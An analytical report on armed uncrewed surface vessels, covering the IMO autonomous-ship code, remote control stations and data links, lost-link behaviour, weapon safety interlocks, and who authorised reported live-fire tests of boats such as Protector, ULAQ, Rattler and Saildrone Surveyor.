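IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO planned to use a December 2026 meeting to set up a trial phase in which governments would report their experience with the code. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The resolution that adopted it also invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. The code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships used only for non-commercial work. It therefore does not apply to armed boats in naval service, whatever their size, and neither would a mandatory version if the IMO kept the same exclusion. The COLREGs, a separate treaty, do apply to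 warships, and Britain and other states have their own rules for naval vessels.

The code's chapter on navigation is still a useful standard for comparison. It divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. The master must approve a voyage plan before the software uses it. Action to avoid a collision must be timely, comply with the COLREGs, and not create another intolerable danger. The code sets no minimum passing distance, so it leaves the vague terms in the COLREGs as they are. It also calls for an override that is simple to use, takes effect immediately, and is independent of the system it overrides.

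## Remote operators, the data link and what happens when it fails

An armed USV usually has two operators, one to drive it and one to work its cameras and weapons. They may sit on a nearby warship, in a van on the coast or at a naval base hundreds of miles away. A data link sends them the boat's pictures, radar contacts and position, and carries their commands back. If the boat and its operators can no longer exchange data, a state called lost link, the boat follows instructions its programmers set in advance, known as its lost-link behaviour. Makers publish very little about this behaviour.

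### Control stations

Rafael says a navy can install the Protector's driving and weapons consoles ashore or on a ship. According to DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, a commander and an operator guide the boat, but this description leaves it unclear who sits at which console.

Meteksan built ULAQ's shore station, with its captain's and gunner's consoles, into a minivan, according to Otonom Haber's *Coastal control station works of the unmanned vessel with a gun* (2021). Naval Technology reports that operators can also run ULAQ from a headquarters or a frigate. Qatar's coast guard uses a shore station to control ULAQ's missions and its weapon, according to Army Recognition's *Qatar Deploys Armed ULAQ USVs for Live Port Security Operations* (2026).

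In September 2017, two people at an arms fair in London operated an Elbit Seagull in Haifa Bay, Israel, about 3,515 km away, over a satellite link. One controlled the boat and the other its sonar, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Remotely Operated Anti-Submarine Warfare Mission* (2017). They were hunting for submarines with a sonar that the boat lowers into the water. This work is slow and tolerates delay much better than a gunfight would.

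| Boat | Where the operators can sit | People or consoles | Published links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Ashore or on a ship | Boat console and mission console | Type not given |
| Seagull | Ashore or on a ship | Two people in the 2017 demonstration | Line-of-sight radio, satellite |
| ULAQ | Minivan, headquarters or ship | Captain's console and gunner's console | Line-of-sight radio, satellite |
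| Rattler | Anywhere with the right laptops | Two people per boat | Type not given |
| MARSEC | A mission control centre | Two people per boat | Type not given |

Marine Technology News' *New Unmanned Vehicle for Maritime Warfare* reports that the station that runs two Seagulls at once can be on a ship or ashore. In MIND Technology's *Elbit offers Multi-Mission, Unmanned Naval Robot*, Elbit manager Hanan Marom attributed the two-boat arrangement to the Seagull's autonomy: "you just tell it what to do, not how to do it". That is plausible for a patrol or a sonar search, but it is harder to see how one weapons operator could handle two boats that meet suspicious vessels at the same moment.

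The person who authorises an attack may not be one of the two people at the consoles. ULAQ's station connects to command centres over Turkish military networks, so a gunner could be waiting for permission from an officer elsewhere. The attack would then depend on two links, one from the boat to the station and one from the station to the officer, and either can fail.

### The Rattler trial

In a trial that the Royal Navy announced on 31 October 2025, sailors, Royal Marines and soldiers piloted five of the navy's seven Rattlers off the coast of Scotland from 500 miles (about 800 km) away. The operators were aboard XV Patrick Blackett, the navy's experimental ship, which was moored in Portsmouth.

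The training lasted 72 hours. The Rattlers practised escorting a foreign warship, and the patrol ship HMS Tyne and the support ship HMS Stirling Castle played the foreign vessels. A small crewed patrol boat, HMS Biter, and a Merlin helicopter worked alongside the Rattlers. Each Rattler had its own pilot and systems operator, so the five boats needed ten people at the controls, and at least twenty if they ran day and night in two shifts.

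The controls run on laptops, which a team can set up at a fixed site or take with it. Before going north, the operators practised in the busy waters of the Solent and off Portland. The Royal Navy says the boats escorted both ships successfully and safely.

The trial is good evidence that small teams can keep several boats near a moving ship from the other end of the country. But escorting leaves a fair amount of room for error, because the boat and the ship travel in roughly the same direction and the gap between them changes slowly. The navy did not mention weapons or report the delay on the link, how often the link dropped out, or whether anyone aboard Biter could have taken over a Rattler.

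That month the navy also described a similar test of the K3 Scout, in which operators at Chivenor in Devon piloted the boat off Portsmouth, more than 150 miles away. The team had connected it to a larger military network within two days, according to the Royal Navy (2025).

### Line-of-sight radio, relay aircraft and satellites

Line-of-sight radio goes straight from one antenna to the other, so the curve of the Earth limits its range. A common approximation for the maximum distance in kilometres is

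d ≈ 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A small boat's antenna might be 3 metres above the water. If the control station has a 30-metre mast, the range is about 30 km. Hills, waves and interference usually reduce it.

Naval Technology gives ULAQ's line-of-sight link a range of more than 200 km. At that distance, the formula requires the other antenna to be about 2,200 metres up, on a mountain or an aircraft. Otonom Haber reports that Meteksan developed the link for reconnaissance aircraft, which explains the figure. The range is probably real for an aircraft in flight, but a van on a beach could not reach a boat 200 km away without a relay.

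An aircraft or drone can relay the signal between the operator and the boat if it flies high enough to have a line of sight to both antennas. The navy then has to keep one in the air for as long as the boat needs control, and an enemy who shoots it down cuts off every boat that depends on it.

Satellites remove the distance limit. The Rattlers were too far away for direct radio, so their signals must have travelled by satellite, or over a land network to a transmitter nearer the boats. According to TWZ's *New Drone Boat Unveiled At Special Operations Conference*, the K3 Scout can use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as well as high-frequency (HF) radio, a 2.4 GHz radio (given only as "2.4") and mobile phone networks. HF radio can reach far beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, but it carries little data, so it could transmit a command to turn for home but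 not live video.

In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The outage showed how much the navy relied on one satellite service. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled with the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. A navy safety report also attributed the problems to radios and a network system from two other suppliers. Adding boats can therefore weaken the link to all of them, even without enemy interference.

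### What delay costs

Every link adds delay. The boat has to compress and send its video, the operator has to see something and react, and the command has to travel back. At 35 knots, the boat covers 18 metres during each second of delay.

The delay depends more on the type of link than on the distance between the operator and the boat. Some communications satellites sit in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where they stay over the same point on the ground. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up to one and down again. The picture sent to the operator and the command sent back each take that long, so nearly half a second passes even if the operator reacts instantly. The boat travels almost 9 metres in that time. If the operator takes one second to react, it travels about 27 metres, more than twice the length of an 11-metre ULAQ. Starlink's satellites orbit at a small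 fraction of that height, so the signal's travel time is only a few thousandths of a second, although computers and ground stations add to the delay.

This delay hardly matters on a waypoint route. If an order to head for a new waypoint arrives one second late, the boat starts its turn 18 metres late but still reaches the waypoint. The boat corrects its steering on board, so the delay does not build up. OECI, an American ocean exploration institute, draws the same distinction for research craft, saying that a person ashore may only need to watch a USV on a planned route but may need to control an underwater robot in real time when it handles objects.

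Delay in the data link makes steering by joystick harder. An operator who sees the boat drifting left pushes the stick right, sees no effect at first, and pushes further. By the time the picture shows the boat responding, it has turned too far. A varying delay is worse than a steady one because the operator cannot learn to allow for it.

Aiming a gun by hand over a slow link would be close to impossible in any sea. If a boat rolls 10° to each side every four seconds, the deck tilts by more than 7° in the fastest half-second of the roll, which would move the aim by about 130 metres at a range of 1,000 metres. An operator reacting to a picture half a second old could not correct for that. Remote weapon stations therefore stabilise the gun on the mount itself, so the correction does not have to cross the link.

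Stabilisation does not correct for the target's own movement. A boat crossing at 30 knots moves nearly 8 metres in half a second, roughly the length of a small attack craft. Software on board can follow the target and keep the gun on it, but the operator still sees the scene half a second late. In that time another boat might cross the line of fire, or someone on the target might raise their hands. The delay matters little in a chase that has lasted ten minutes, but much more when the operator has two seconds to decide.

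### Staffing Britain's 1st Autonomous Squadron

The Royal Navy commissioned its 1st Autonomous Squadron in Portsmouth on 5 November 2026. According to *Royal Navy establishes first autonomous squadron as hybrid fleet takes shape* (Bahtic, 2026), the squadron has around 180 people, as many as a Type 23 frigate, and they work in two watches so that it can operate around the clock. During the ceremony, operators drove K3s and Rattlers around Portsmouth Harbour from a control hub.

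*Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron* (Allison, 2026) reports that the squadron is starting with Rattlers for training and K3 Scouts. The BBC expected a first operational deployment within months, according to *Royal Navy Commissions First Autonomous Boat Squadron* (Fox and Lion, 2026).

The navy has not said how many boats the squadron will have. The squadron replaces Project Beehive, under which the navy planned to buy 20 new USVs. If all 20 are K3s and transfer along with the seven Rattlers, the squadron will have 27 boats. With two watches of 90 people each, there would be about 3.3 people on watch per boat (90 ÷ 27).

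The squadron's 90 people include mechanics, mission planners and commanders. If every boat were at sea with a two-person team, as in the Rattler trial, 54 people would be at the controls. The other 36 would have to do everything else, and nobody could be ill, on leave or on a course. The squadron could manage this for a short exercise, but probably not for weeks. With nine boats at sea, it would have ten people per boat, which would be much easier to sustain.

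The K3 may need fewer operators than the Rattler. AV, an American company that supplies navigation and swarming software for the K3, told TWZ that it had run three USVs at once in Britain. AV did not say how many people that took, and the navy has published no crew ratio for the K3.

MINDEF says two people can operate one of Singapore's MARSEC boats, compared with a base crew of 23 for one of the navy's crewed littoral mission vessels. The figure of two counts only the operators, while a ship's crew also cook, stand watches and repair machinery at sea. Uncrewed boats still need repairs, but the people who do them are ashore and are not counted. Across both watches, the British squadron would have almost seven people for each of its 27 boats.

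### What a boat can do when the link fails

A boat must first detect that it has lost the link. The control station and the boat commonly exchange short "heartbeat" messages, and the boat treats the link as lost if none arrives within a set time. If that time is too short, the boat could abandon its mission because a wave briefly blocked the antenna, but with a 30-second limit, a boat at 35 knots travels 540 metres with nobody in control before it reacts.

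The boat can then do one of several things.

| Behaviour | What it offers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The operators know roughly where to look for it | It drifts, obstructs other vessels and is easy to seize |
| Loiter | It holds its position and waits for the link to return | It burns fuel and has to avoid traffic by itself |
| Return | It may regain contact on the way, and the navy keeps the boat | An enemy can follow it home |
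| Continue the route | Jamming does not end the mission | Nobody can change its orders or correct a mistake |
| Disable or destroy itself | An enemy does not get a working boat | A false alarm costs the navy the boat and may hurt people nearby |

Engineers can combine these. A boat might loiter for ten minutes, then head home, and disable itself only if someone climbs aboard. The best choice also depends on where the boat is. A boat that stops in the crowded Singapore Strait becomes an obstacle, while one that stops for an hour on an empty stretch of ocean may only drift a mile or so.

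Some of these behaviours depend on other automation. A boat needs only an engine cut-off to stop, but it needs collision avoidance to return through shipping. If jamming has also blocked satellite navigation, it needs another way to find its position. AV says its system for the K3 can fix the boat's position to within 100 metres using the sky, the sun, the moon, the stars, motion sensors and signals from Inmarsat communications satellites. That would be accurate enough to reach a rendezvous in open water, but not to enter a narrow harbour.

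### What makers say about lost link

Elbit Systems makes the clearest statement about a gunboat in *New Vision and Analysis Capability Improves Autonomy and Safety* (2021), saying that the Seagull can complete missions autonomously without communications with its control station. This corresponds to continuing the route when the link fails. Elbit does not say whether the Seagull always does this or only when its operators choose it beforehand. It also does not say which missions it means, so the claim may cover sonar surveys but not armed patrols.

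Aselsan makes a similar claim for its explosive boats, Albatros-S and TUFAN, for which carrying on can mean completing an attack.

Public descriptions of the other boats leave the question open:

- **Protector:** Rafael lists five ways of steering the boat but no lost-link behaviour.
- **ULAQ:** The makers advertise an encrypted link that resists jamming, and do not say what the boat does if it fails anyway. They are now adding more autonomy and more backup systems, partly because of experience with the boats in Qatar, according to Ocean News' *Turkey Takes Its Unmanned Systems Ambition to the Seas*.
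- **Rattler:** With a pre-programmed route, a Rattler might be able to continue or return alone, but the Royal Navy has not said that it does.
- **K3 Scout:** AV lists four kinds of link, which makes losing all of them less likely, but gives no behaviour for when that happens.
- **MARSEC:** Singapore's defence ministry describes the boat's automatic navigation in detail. It does not say where the boat goes without its operators.

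The American boats affected by the Starlink outage evidently stayed where they were. Their programmers may have set them to stop, or may have given them no instructions to do anything else.

Navies have reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that a boat always stops, or always takes the shortest way home, could plan for it. But a government could say that its boats have a tested lost-link behaviour, and that their weapons are safe while it runs, without revealing the route home. In *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026), the British defence minister Luke Pollard says all the Royal Navy's autonomous vessels operate under Defence Maritime Regulations, the ministry's safety and environmental framework, and that work on regulating and classifying USVs continues, but he does not mention lost link.

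### Loaded weapons and attacks already approved

Bringing a vessel home safely after its data link fails does not ensure that its weapons are safe. A briefing on the US military's safety guide for unmanned systems, published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, lists losing communications and losing control of the weapons as separate hazards, along with accidental firing, firing at the wrong target and an unsafe return to base. The Pentagon updated the guide in August 2021 to help the armed services review such systems, according to DoD (2022).

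If the data link fails while a remotely operated machine gun is firing, the gun's design determines whether it stops. In one possible design, the gun fires only while it keeps receiving the operator's signal, so losing the link ends the burst. In another, the operator sends one command to start and another to stop. If the link fails between the two, the gun may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. The obvious principle is that the absence of a signal should always mean "do not fire". Rafael, Elbit and Meteksan do not explain in their public descriptions how their boats handle a link failure during firing.

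A gun that cannot fire may still have a round in the chamber. Someone has to approach the returning boat and unload the gun without being able to confirm over the link that it is safe. Returning to a busy harbour could endanger people who would have been safe if the boat had waited offshore.

An operator approves an attack based on what they know at the time. If the link then fails before the boat fires, the situation may change without the operator knowing. A target making 15 knots may be 2.5 nautical miles away after ten minutes, and a fishing boat may be in its place. The target's crew may also have surrendered, or the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire. On a gunboat, the simplest answer is for the approval to lapse when the link fails. The operator can approve the attack again once contact returns.

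A missile in flight is different because it may be impossible to cancel. Baird Maritime reports that ULAQ's missiles are laser-guided, and such missiles generally home in on laser light reflected from the target. If equipment on the boat keeps the laser on the target, the missile could still hit it after the operator loses contact. If losing the link switches the laser off, the missile may miss and land somewhere unintended. Engineers have to decide beforehand which outcome is less dangerous, which can depend on what is near the target.

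One-way attack boats leave even less room for an approval to lapse, because the boat is the weapon. How long an approval remains valid without contact is also a matter of national policy, which software can enforce but a software default should not decide.

### When the controlling ship sinks

A USV may regain a failed link, but it cannot regain a control ship that has sunk. Navies are beginning to face this risk as they move from harbour trials to operations with the fleet. In October 2026 the US Navy sent a USV to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what would happen to such vessels if their controlling ship were lost. The navy had not named the USV or its payload. A week earlier, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, had warned that the achievements of uncrewed systems in Ukraine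 would be much harder to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific.

In a trial announced in December 2026, Britain's Royal Navy launched and recovered a Kraken K3 drone boat from a warship, HMS Stirling Castle, for the first time. An inflatable cradle carried the boat into the water, and for recovery the ship towed the cradle so that the K3 could drive back in, according to Forces News' *Royal Navy puts Kraken drone boat through first warship launch*.

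For a boat launched this way, "return" normally means going back to the ship. If the ship has sunk, the boat would arrive among survivors and rescue vessels, possibly with a loaded gun. Land may also be out of range, since the K3 can travel at most about 650 nautical miles and ULAQ 400 km (about 216 nautical miles). In mid-ocean, a small boat without its ship will run out of fuel unless someone else collects it.

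Another ship could take over, but it would need a compatible control station, a working link and the right encryption keys. Its crew would also need to know what the boat was doing, which orders applied and whether anyone had approved an attack. If the first ship's crew approved an attack and their ship then sank, the new operators might not know about the approval, so in a careful handover they would cancel all earlier approvals and require new ones.

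Security measures can prevent a handover of control. Baird Maritime reports that ULAQ's encrypted link prevents any platform except its dedicated control station from operating it. This protects the boat from hijacking, but a frigate without such a station, or without the right keys, could not take control of a ULAQ that had lost contact with its own station.

Control from shore avoids some of this. If HMS Tyne had sunk during the Rattler trial, the operators in Portsmouth could still have controlled their boats. But a shore station depends on long-distance links, and an enemy can attack it too. The Rattler's portable laptops should make it easier to keep a second team ready elsewhere, though the Royal Navy has described no test in which one team took over the boats after another was suddenly lost.

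### Capture

Admirals have worried about losing these boats to an enemy since the beginning. The US Navy first deployed a USV in 2003, in the Persian Gulf. The boat survived, but when the strike group came home, the navy's chief first asked whether it had been taken, lost or attacked, according to a Defence Connect article by a company in the industry.

An enemy that captures a boat also gets its computers, which may hold encryption keys, recordings, maps of where the boat has been and the software that recognises targets. The enemy could use the keys to try to read messages to other boats, or study the software to learn what it fails to detect. Navies can limit the damage by storing little data on board, changing keys often and having the boat erase them if someone tampers with it.

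Sinking or blowing up the boat is more thorough but much riskier. The first people to reach a drifting boat may be fishermen who think its crew need help. A sensor that detects someone on deck cannot distinguish a rescuer from a hostile boarder, and a faulty sensor could destroy the boat while the navy's own sailors are recovering it. Public descriptions of the Protector, Seagull, ULAQ and Rattler mention no self-destruct system. Erasing the encryption keys and disabling the engine would protect most of the secrets without endangering anyone who comes alongside.

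### Jamming and the pressure for more autonomy

Following a route and avoiding traffic are the easiest tasks to handle on board, and software there already does them. A boat that can do both can keep moving when its data link is jammed, but its operators cannot authorise it to fire. In a 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the naval analyst Jennifer Parker writes that the large uncrewed warships Britain plans may operate alone for periods, but that passing them targets and authorising attacks will still need reliable communications, and an enemy will contest the radio spectrum.

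If a navy requires human approval to fire, an enemy can stop an uncrewed boat's weapons by cutting its data link, without destroying the boat. This is the strongest military reason for letting software fire, and it will get stronger as navies buy more boats and rely on them for a larger share of their missiles. The fleet could lose a crewed warship if an uncrewed missile ship loses its link during an air attack, whereas losing contact with a patrol boat for an hour is a nuisance.

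The same conditions make independent firing more dangerous. An enemy who is jamming the link may also interfere with satellite navigation and use decoys, so the software would choose targets with worse information and nobody to check its choices. A commander could not stop a mistaken attack, or even learn of it, until contact returned.

Navies can also reduce the pressure in other ways. They can give a boat several kinds of link, as the makers of the K3 have done, although extra links help less if one attack can stop them all. They can put a crewed ship or aircraft close enough for a short-range link that is harder to block. Software on the boat can also send a still picture and a short description of a contact instead of continuous video, which needs far less data and still leaves the decision with a person. At the Devon exercise, the Royal Navy tested a communications network under poor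 conditions, and it says the network can keep operating without relying on satellites. It did not report using the network to send an order to fire.

Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink is worth the risk of an outage because it is cheap and works almost everywhere. He is probably right about patrols and surveillance, since a boat that loses contact can usually wait. A navy that wants to fire weapons over the same link has to decide before the boat sails whether it can accept being unable to fire them during an outage.

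## How guns and missiles are fired from an uncrewed boat

Before the operator of an armed USV decides whether to fire, software may have found the target, tracked it and aimed the gun. How well the operator's decision works as a check on the software depends on what the camera shows, how long the operator has to look, and how readily the operator accepts the software's description of the target.

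### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a boat with a 12.7 mm machine gun is guarding a harbour when a small craft appears 4 km away, heading towards it. The table shows the firing sequence for this engagement. Makers rarely describe the whole sequence for one boat, so the table combines features common on remote weapon stations.

| Step | What software does | What the operator does | What prevents a shot |
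|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks out the craft on radar or video and turns the camera towards it | Looks at the new contact | The gun's firing circuit has no power |
| Track | Keeps the camera on the craft and estimates its course and speed | Checks that the software is following the right craft | The circuit still has no power |
| Identify | May suggest a label, such as "small boat" | Compares the label with the picture and with radio or loudspeaker replies | The circuit still has no power |
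| Select | May rank several contacts by distance or speed | Chooses one | The mount will not aim at blocked directions, such as the boat's own mast |
| Authorise | Passes the picture and position to a commander | Obtains permission, then arms the gun | Arming takes a separate switch |
| Fire | Calculates where to aim and holds the gun there | Presses the trigger | The gun needs both the arming signal and the trigger signal |
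| Assess | Keeps tracking and recording | Decides whether to fire again | The operator releases the trigger and disarms the gun |

Software helps most with aiming. It uses gyroscopes on the mount to cancel the boat's roll and pitch, though an error of a twentieth of a degree would still move the shot almost a metre at a range of 1,000 metres. Tracking software finds the target again in each video frame and draws a box around it on the operator's screen. It can lose a small craft behind a wave or jump to another boat that crosses in front, so the operator has to keep checking that the box is around the right boat.

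The gun mount on BAE Systems' P950, a 9.5-metre British test boat, carried a thermal imager, a low-light camera and a laser rangefinder, according to Janes' *P950 unmanned testbed set for weapon firings*. The rangefinder measures distance by timing a pulse of light to the target and back.

The software also has to aim ahead of a moving target, a correction called lead. Let r and v be the target's position and velocity relative to the boat, as in the collision calculation. If the bullet's average speed is s, the bullet meets the target after the time t that solves

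|r + vt| = st

and the gun has to point towards r + vt, where the target will be.

A 12.7 mm bullet takes roughly 1.5 seconds to travel 1,000 metres. A craft crossing at 30 knots moves 23 metres in that time, so the gun has to point about 1.3° ahead of it. The gun also has to point slightly upwards, because the bullet falls by about 10 metres on the way. This calculation does not establish whether the craft is hostile, and it is accurate only if the craft keeps going straight. If the craft turns hard, with a sideways acceleration half that of gravity, it will be about 5.5 metres from the predicted point and the burst may miss.

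### What prevents a shot without approval

The strongest barriers to unintended firing are physical. On many remotely operated machine guns, an electromagnet works the trigger, and an arming switch can cut its power. A firing command from faulty software would then have no effect. The switch protects much less if it is only a setting in the same software, because one fault could both change the setting and send the command. Some mounts can also cock the gun remotely, so the chamber can stay empty until an engagement begins.

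The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends such barriers in general terms. Under the guide, crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible. Designers should make the system obey only valid commands from whoever has authorised control, prevent it from firing into its own structure, and keep any single failure from causing a serious hazard. The guide leaves the choice of switches and circuits to each programme, so it does not prove that any particular boat has these barriers.

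The guide allows a weapon to fire with the consent of a human, or of a "control entity", which may be a human or software, under criteria that an operator has set or verified. Autonomous systems should engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. A boat that fired by itself on a type of target chosen before it sailed could therefore follow this advice, although the guide does not override separate American policy on autonomous weapons.

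The guide also proposes "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or a simple, predictable program reviews the planned actions of more complex software. On a gunboat, such a program might check that the operator has armed the gun, that the approval is recent, and that the barrel points in a permitted direction. Engineers can test a few fixed checks far more thoroughly than a neural network that recognises boats. But the program can't check whether the operator was right to approve the shot.

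### After a missile leaves the boat

An operator who sees a mistake can stop a machine gun within about a second, but a missile may continue without any further human decision. The American think tank CNAS (2021) describes "fire-and-forget" weapons, which complete the attack by themselves after a person fires them. People can control those weapons only until launch.

The missiles on these boats differ in this respect:

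- **Cirit**, the laser-guided Turkish missile on ULAQ, needs a laser held on the target until impact, so an operator may be able to spoil the shot by moving the beam.
- **Spike ER**, an Israeli missile with a range of up to 8 km, can work as a fire-and-forget weapon, or the operator can steer it after launch, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel's Rafael Test-Fires Spike Missiles Using Protector USV*.
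- **JAGM**, an American missile, has both a laser seeker and a radar seeker. With radar it can home in without anyone pointing a laser at the target.

A missile averaging 250 metres per second takes 16 seconds to travel 4 km, and a craft crossing at 30 knots moves almost 250 metres in that time. If the data link holds, an operator who can steer the missile has those seconds to notice a mistake and turn the missile away.

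### Automating everything up to the trigger

In 2019 the US Navy showed an armed 40-foot boat, the Expeditionary Warfare USV. According to NAVSEA, its weapon system identified targets with video and infrared cameras, alerted the operator, and worked out the aim. The operator, on shore or aboard a ship, chose which targets to engage and when.

The gun's software was the Automated Remote Engagement System (ARES), which is unrelated to the Turkish shipyard Ares. Naval News' *SAS 2019* (2019) explains that ARES adds automatic detection, tracking and fire control to existing remote weapon stations and does most of a gunner's low-level tasks. It can also work out a target's location and follow pre-programmed tactics. The boat's Hellfire missiles had a separate launcher and control system.

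The navy laboratory that developed ARES demonstrated it on an uncrewed boat on the Potomac River in 2018 (NSWC Dahlgren Division, 2021). The laboratory says the prototype automated large parts of the firing sequence and needed very little from the data link. This makes the gun more useful when the link is poor, and the operator's approval may be one of the few signals still sent over it.

NAVSEA's account of the July 2019 exercise off North Carolina does not describe any live fire. Bob Gripshover, who managed the project's technical work, said the aim was to help people react fast enough to several incoming threats: "We’re not trying to develop weapons where the machine is in control."

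British researchers have automated launches, but only of non-lethal devices. In January 2022 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory announced a two-week trial in Portland Harbour with MAST-13, an experimental uncrewed boat. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Patrol Boats Take Another Step Forward* (2022), the team remotely operated a long-range loudspeaker and deployed equipment for stopping a suspect craft. Alasdair Gilchrist, the programme manager, said the team had also written algorithms to control and launch non-lethal devices autonomously.

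### Live firings from Israeli boats

Rafael fired several Spike missiles from a Protector and hit simulated enemy targets. IsraelDefense's *Rafael Completes First-Ever Missile Firing from its "Protector" USV* reported the tests in March 2017, and The Jerusalem Post's *First Spike missile launch from unmanned Israeli Navy vehicle* dates the firing to the previous December. Both describe the missiles and the Mini-Typhoon gun as remotely operated. Rafael said a navy could use the missiles from a command room or another vessel, but neither report gives the operator's location during the test or names the person who decided to fire. They also give no date or target for any firing of the Protector's gun.

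In a later demonstration for NATO, a NATO ship reported a swarm of hostile vessels to headquarters, and a Protector was then sent to identify them from long range. The Protector simulated a Spike launch, without firing a real missile, only after an order to neutralise one of the vessels, according to IsraelDefense's *Rafael’s Protector USV Conducts Successful Missile Firing Demo for NATO*. This puts human authorisation between identification and firing, though the article does not say who gave the order.

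Elbit's Seagull can carry a gun and torpedoes, but its 2022 trials with the Royal Navy tested minehunting. The success rate reported in ASDNews' *Elbit UK's Seagull USV Achieves 100% Success Rate* (2022) is therefore not evidence of how well the boat finds or hits an armed opponent.

### ULAQ's missile and gun tests

ULAQ fired Cirit missiles off Antalya during the Turkish Navy's Denizkurdu exercise in May 2021. The team launched a missile with measuring equipment on 26 May and one with a live warhead the next day, according to Naval News' *Turkey’s ULAQ USCV hits the target during Denizkurdu 2021 exercise* (2021). The second missile hit a laser-reflecting target on an island 4 km away while the boat moved at high speed. Operators controlled the boat from a coastal station.

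Accounts disagree about the number of missiles fired. Shephard's *Ulaq progress continues with first live firing test* describes a rehearsal followed by two Cirit missiles fired at a stationary target. Sariibrahimoglu's *Turkey test fires 12.7 mm RCWS integrated into armed unmanned surface vessel* also reports two, both with live warheads. Whichever number is correct, the boat could hit a prepared, stationary target from 4 km.

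The operator's role is less clear. Naval News writes that ULAQ "designated the target itself". In missile firing, designating a target usually means pointing a laser at it, so the phrase probably means that the boat used its own laser instead of relying on an aircraft or another ship. A reader could easily think it means that software chose the target. TurDef's *ULAQ shows its teeth* (2021) reports that operators directed the boat to the firing area from the coastal station, and that the missile was launched after the boat's cameras detected the target, but it does not identify who fired it.

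The Maritime Executive's *ARES Shipyard Completes Live-Fire Testing With Armed Unmanned Vessel* (2021) calls ULAQ "fully autonomous" and credits the vessel with detecting and destroying the target. The Turkish defence ministry's statement, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Turkey’s 1st unmanned marine craft hits target in military drill* (2021), also says the boat fired and does not mention an operator. The coastal station has a gunner's console, so by far the most likely explanation is that a person decided to fire, but none of these accounts confirms it.

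ULAQ's makers announced on 24 January 2022 that they had test-fired a 12.7 mm gun from the boat, according to Shephard's *Ulaq test-fires 12.7mm RWS*. The announcement does not include the date of the firing, the target, the range, the operator's location or who decided to fire. Another Turkish boat, Dearsan's Salvo, passed a more demanding test on 25 May 2022, when its Cirit missile hit a moving target in the Sea of Marmara, according to Yaylali's *Dearsan USV Salvo conducts first live-firing trial* (2022).

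### The P950 trials in Britain

BAE gives the clearest account of who would decide to fire. According to BAE Systems (2019), the P950 could navigate by itself and take up a suitable position relative to a threat, but a trained operator would make "the final decision on engagement and targeting", so there would be a human in the loop. The software still influences that decision, because the position it chooses determines what the camera can see and which other vessels are in the line of fire.

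BAE tested the weapon in stages. Engineers fitted the gun mount, called Seahawk, in late 2018 and completed its firing trials in February 2019, according to Naval News' *BAE Systems Completes P950 RIB USV Trials with MSI RWS*. In March 2019 the gun tracked fast, manoeuvring craft in rough water, according to *MSI-DS at Commando Warrior*, published by its maker, MSI-Defence Systems. The engagements were simulated, so they tested the tracking but not whether bullets would hit.

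Janes then reported that BAE would carry out the first live firings from the P950, with a remote operator, on 12–16 August at West Freugh, a Ministry of Defence range in south-west Scotland. If those were to be the first, the mount must have been on land or on another vessel during the February trials. The Janes report appeared before the August dates, so it shows only that the firings were planned.

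### The missiles at RIMPAC 2026

The most recent major firing took place near Hawaii during RIMPAC 2026, a large American-led naval exercise. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced on 20 August that a 20-metre Saildrone Surveyor had launched two JAGM missiles, using target data for a craft standing in for a fast attack boat. The company does not give the date of the firing or say whether either missile hit anything. The boat had left Pearl Harbor on 8 July, according to Naval News' *JAGM-Armed Saildrone Surveyor USV Joins RIMPAC 2026* (2026).

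Both companies say the launch used the navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System, which they call a remotely operated combat system, although Saildrone (2026) presents the firing as an advance in "autonomous naval warfare". The system shares the initials ARES with the software on the 2019 boat, but the companies do not say whether the two are related. They also do not say where the operator sat or who approved the launch.

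TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026) states that the decision to use the weapons stayed with a human. This is probably right, since a remotely operated system needs an operator, but it is the reporter's interpretation, and the companies' announcements do not confirm it.

An earlier American test has a similarly misleading description. In October 2023 a Textron boat sank a target with six South Korean Poniard guided rockets while an uncrewed aircraft kept watch. The US Navy called this the "first complete unmanned kill chain", according to Naval News' *NAVSEA Showcases Development of Armed Small USVs*. "Unmanned" here means that nobody was aboard the vehicles, and people elsewhere could still have made every decision. The navy also called the test the first live missile firing from a small USV, although Protector and ULAQ had both fired missiles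 years before.

The table brings together the live firings and the planned British one.

| Boat and date | Weapon and target | Where the operator was | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector, December 2016 | Several Spike missiles at simulated enemy targets | Not given | Not given |
| P950, planned for August 2019 | 12.7 mm gun, target not given | Away from the boat, exact place not given | An operator, under BAE's stated design |
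| ULAQ, May 2021 | Cirit missiles at a stationary target 4 km away | Coastal station | Not given |
| ULAQ, announced January 2022 | 12.7 mm gun, target not given | Not given | Not given |
| Textron boat, October 2023 | Six Poniard rockets at a surface target | Not given | Not given |
| Saildrone Surveyor, summer 2026 | Two JAGMs, with data on a simulated fast craft | Not given | A human according to TechRadar, not given by the makers |

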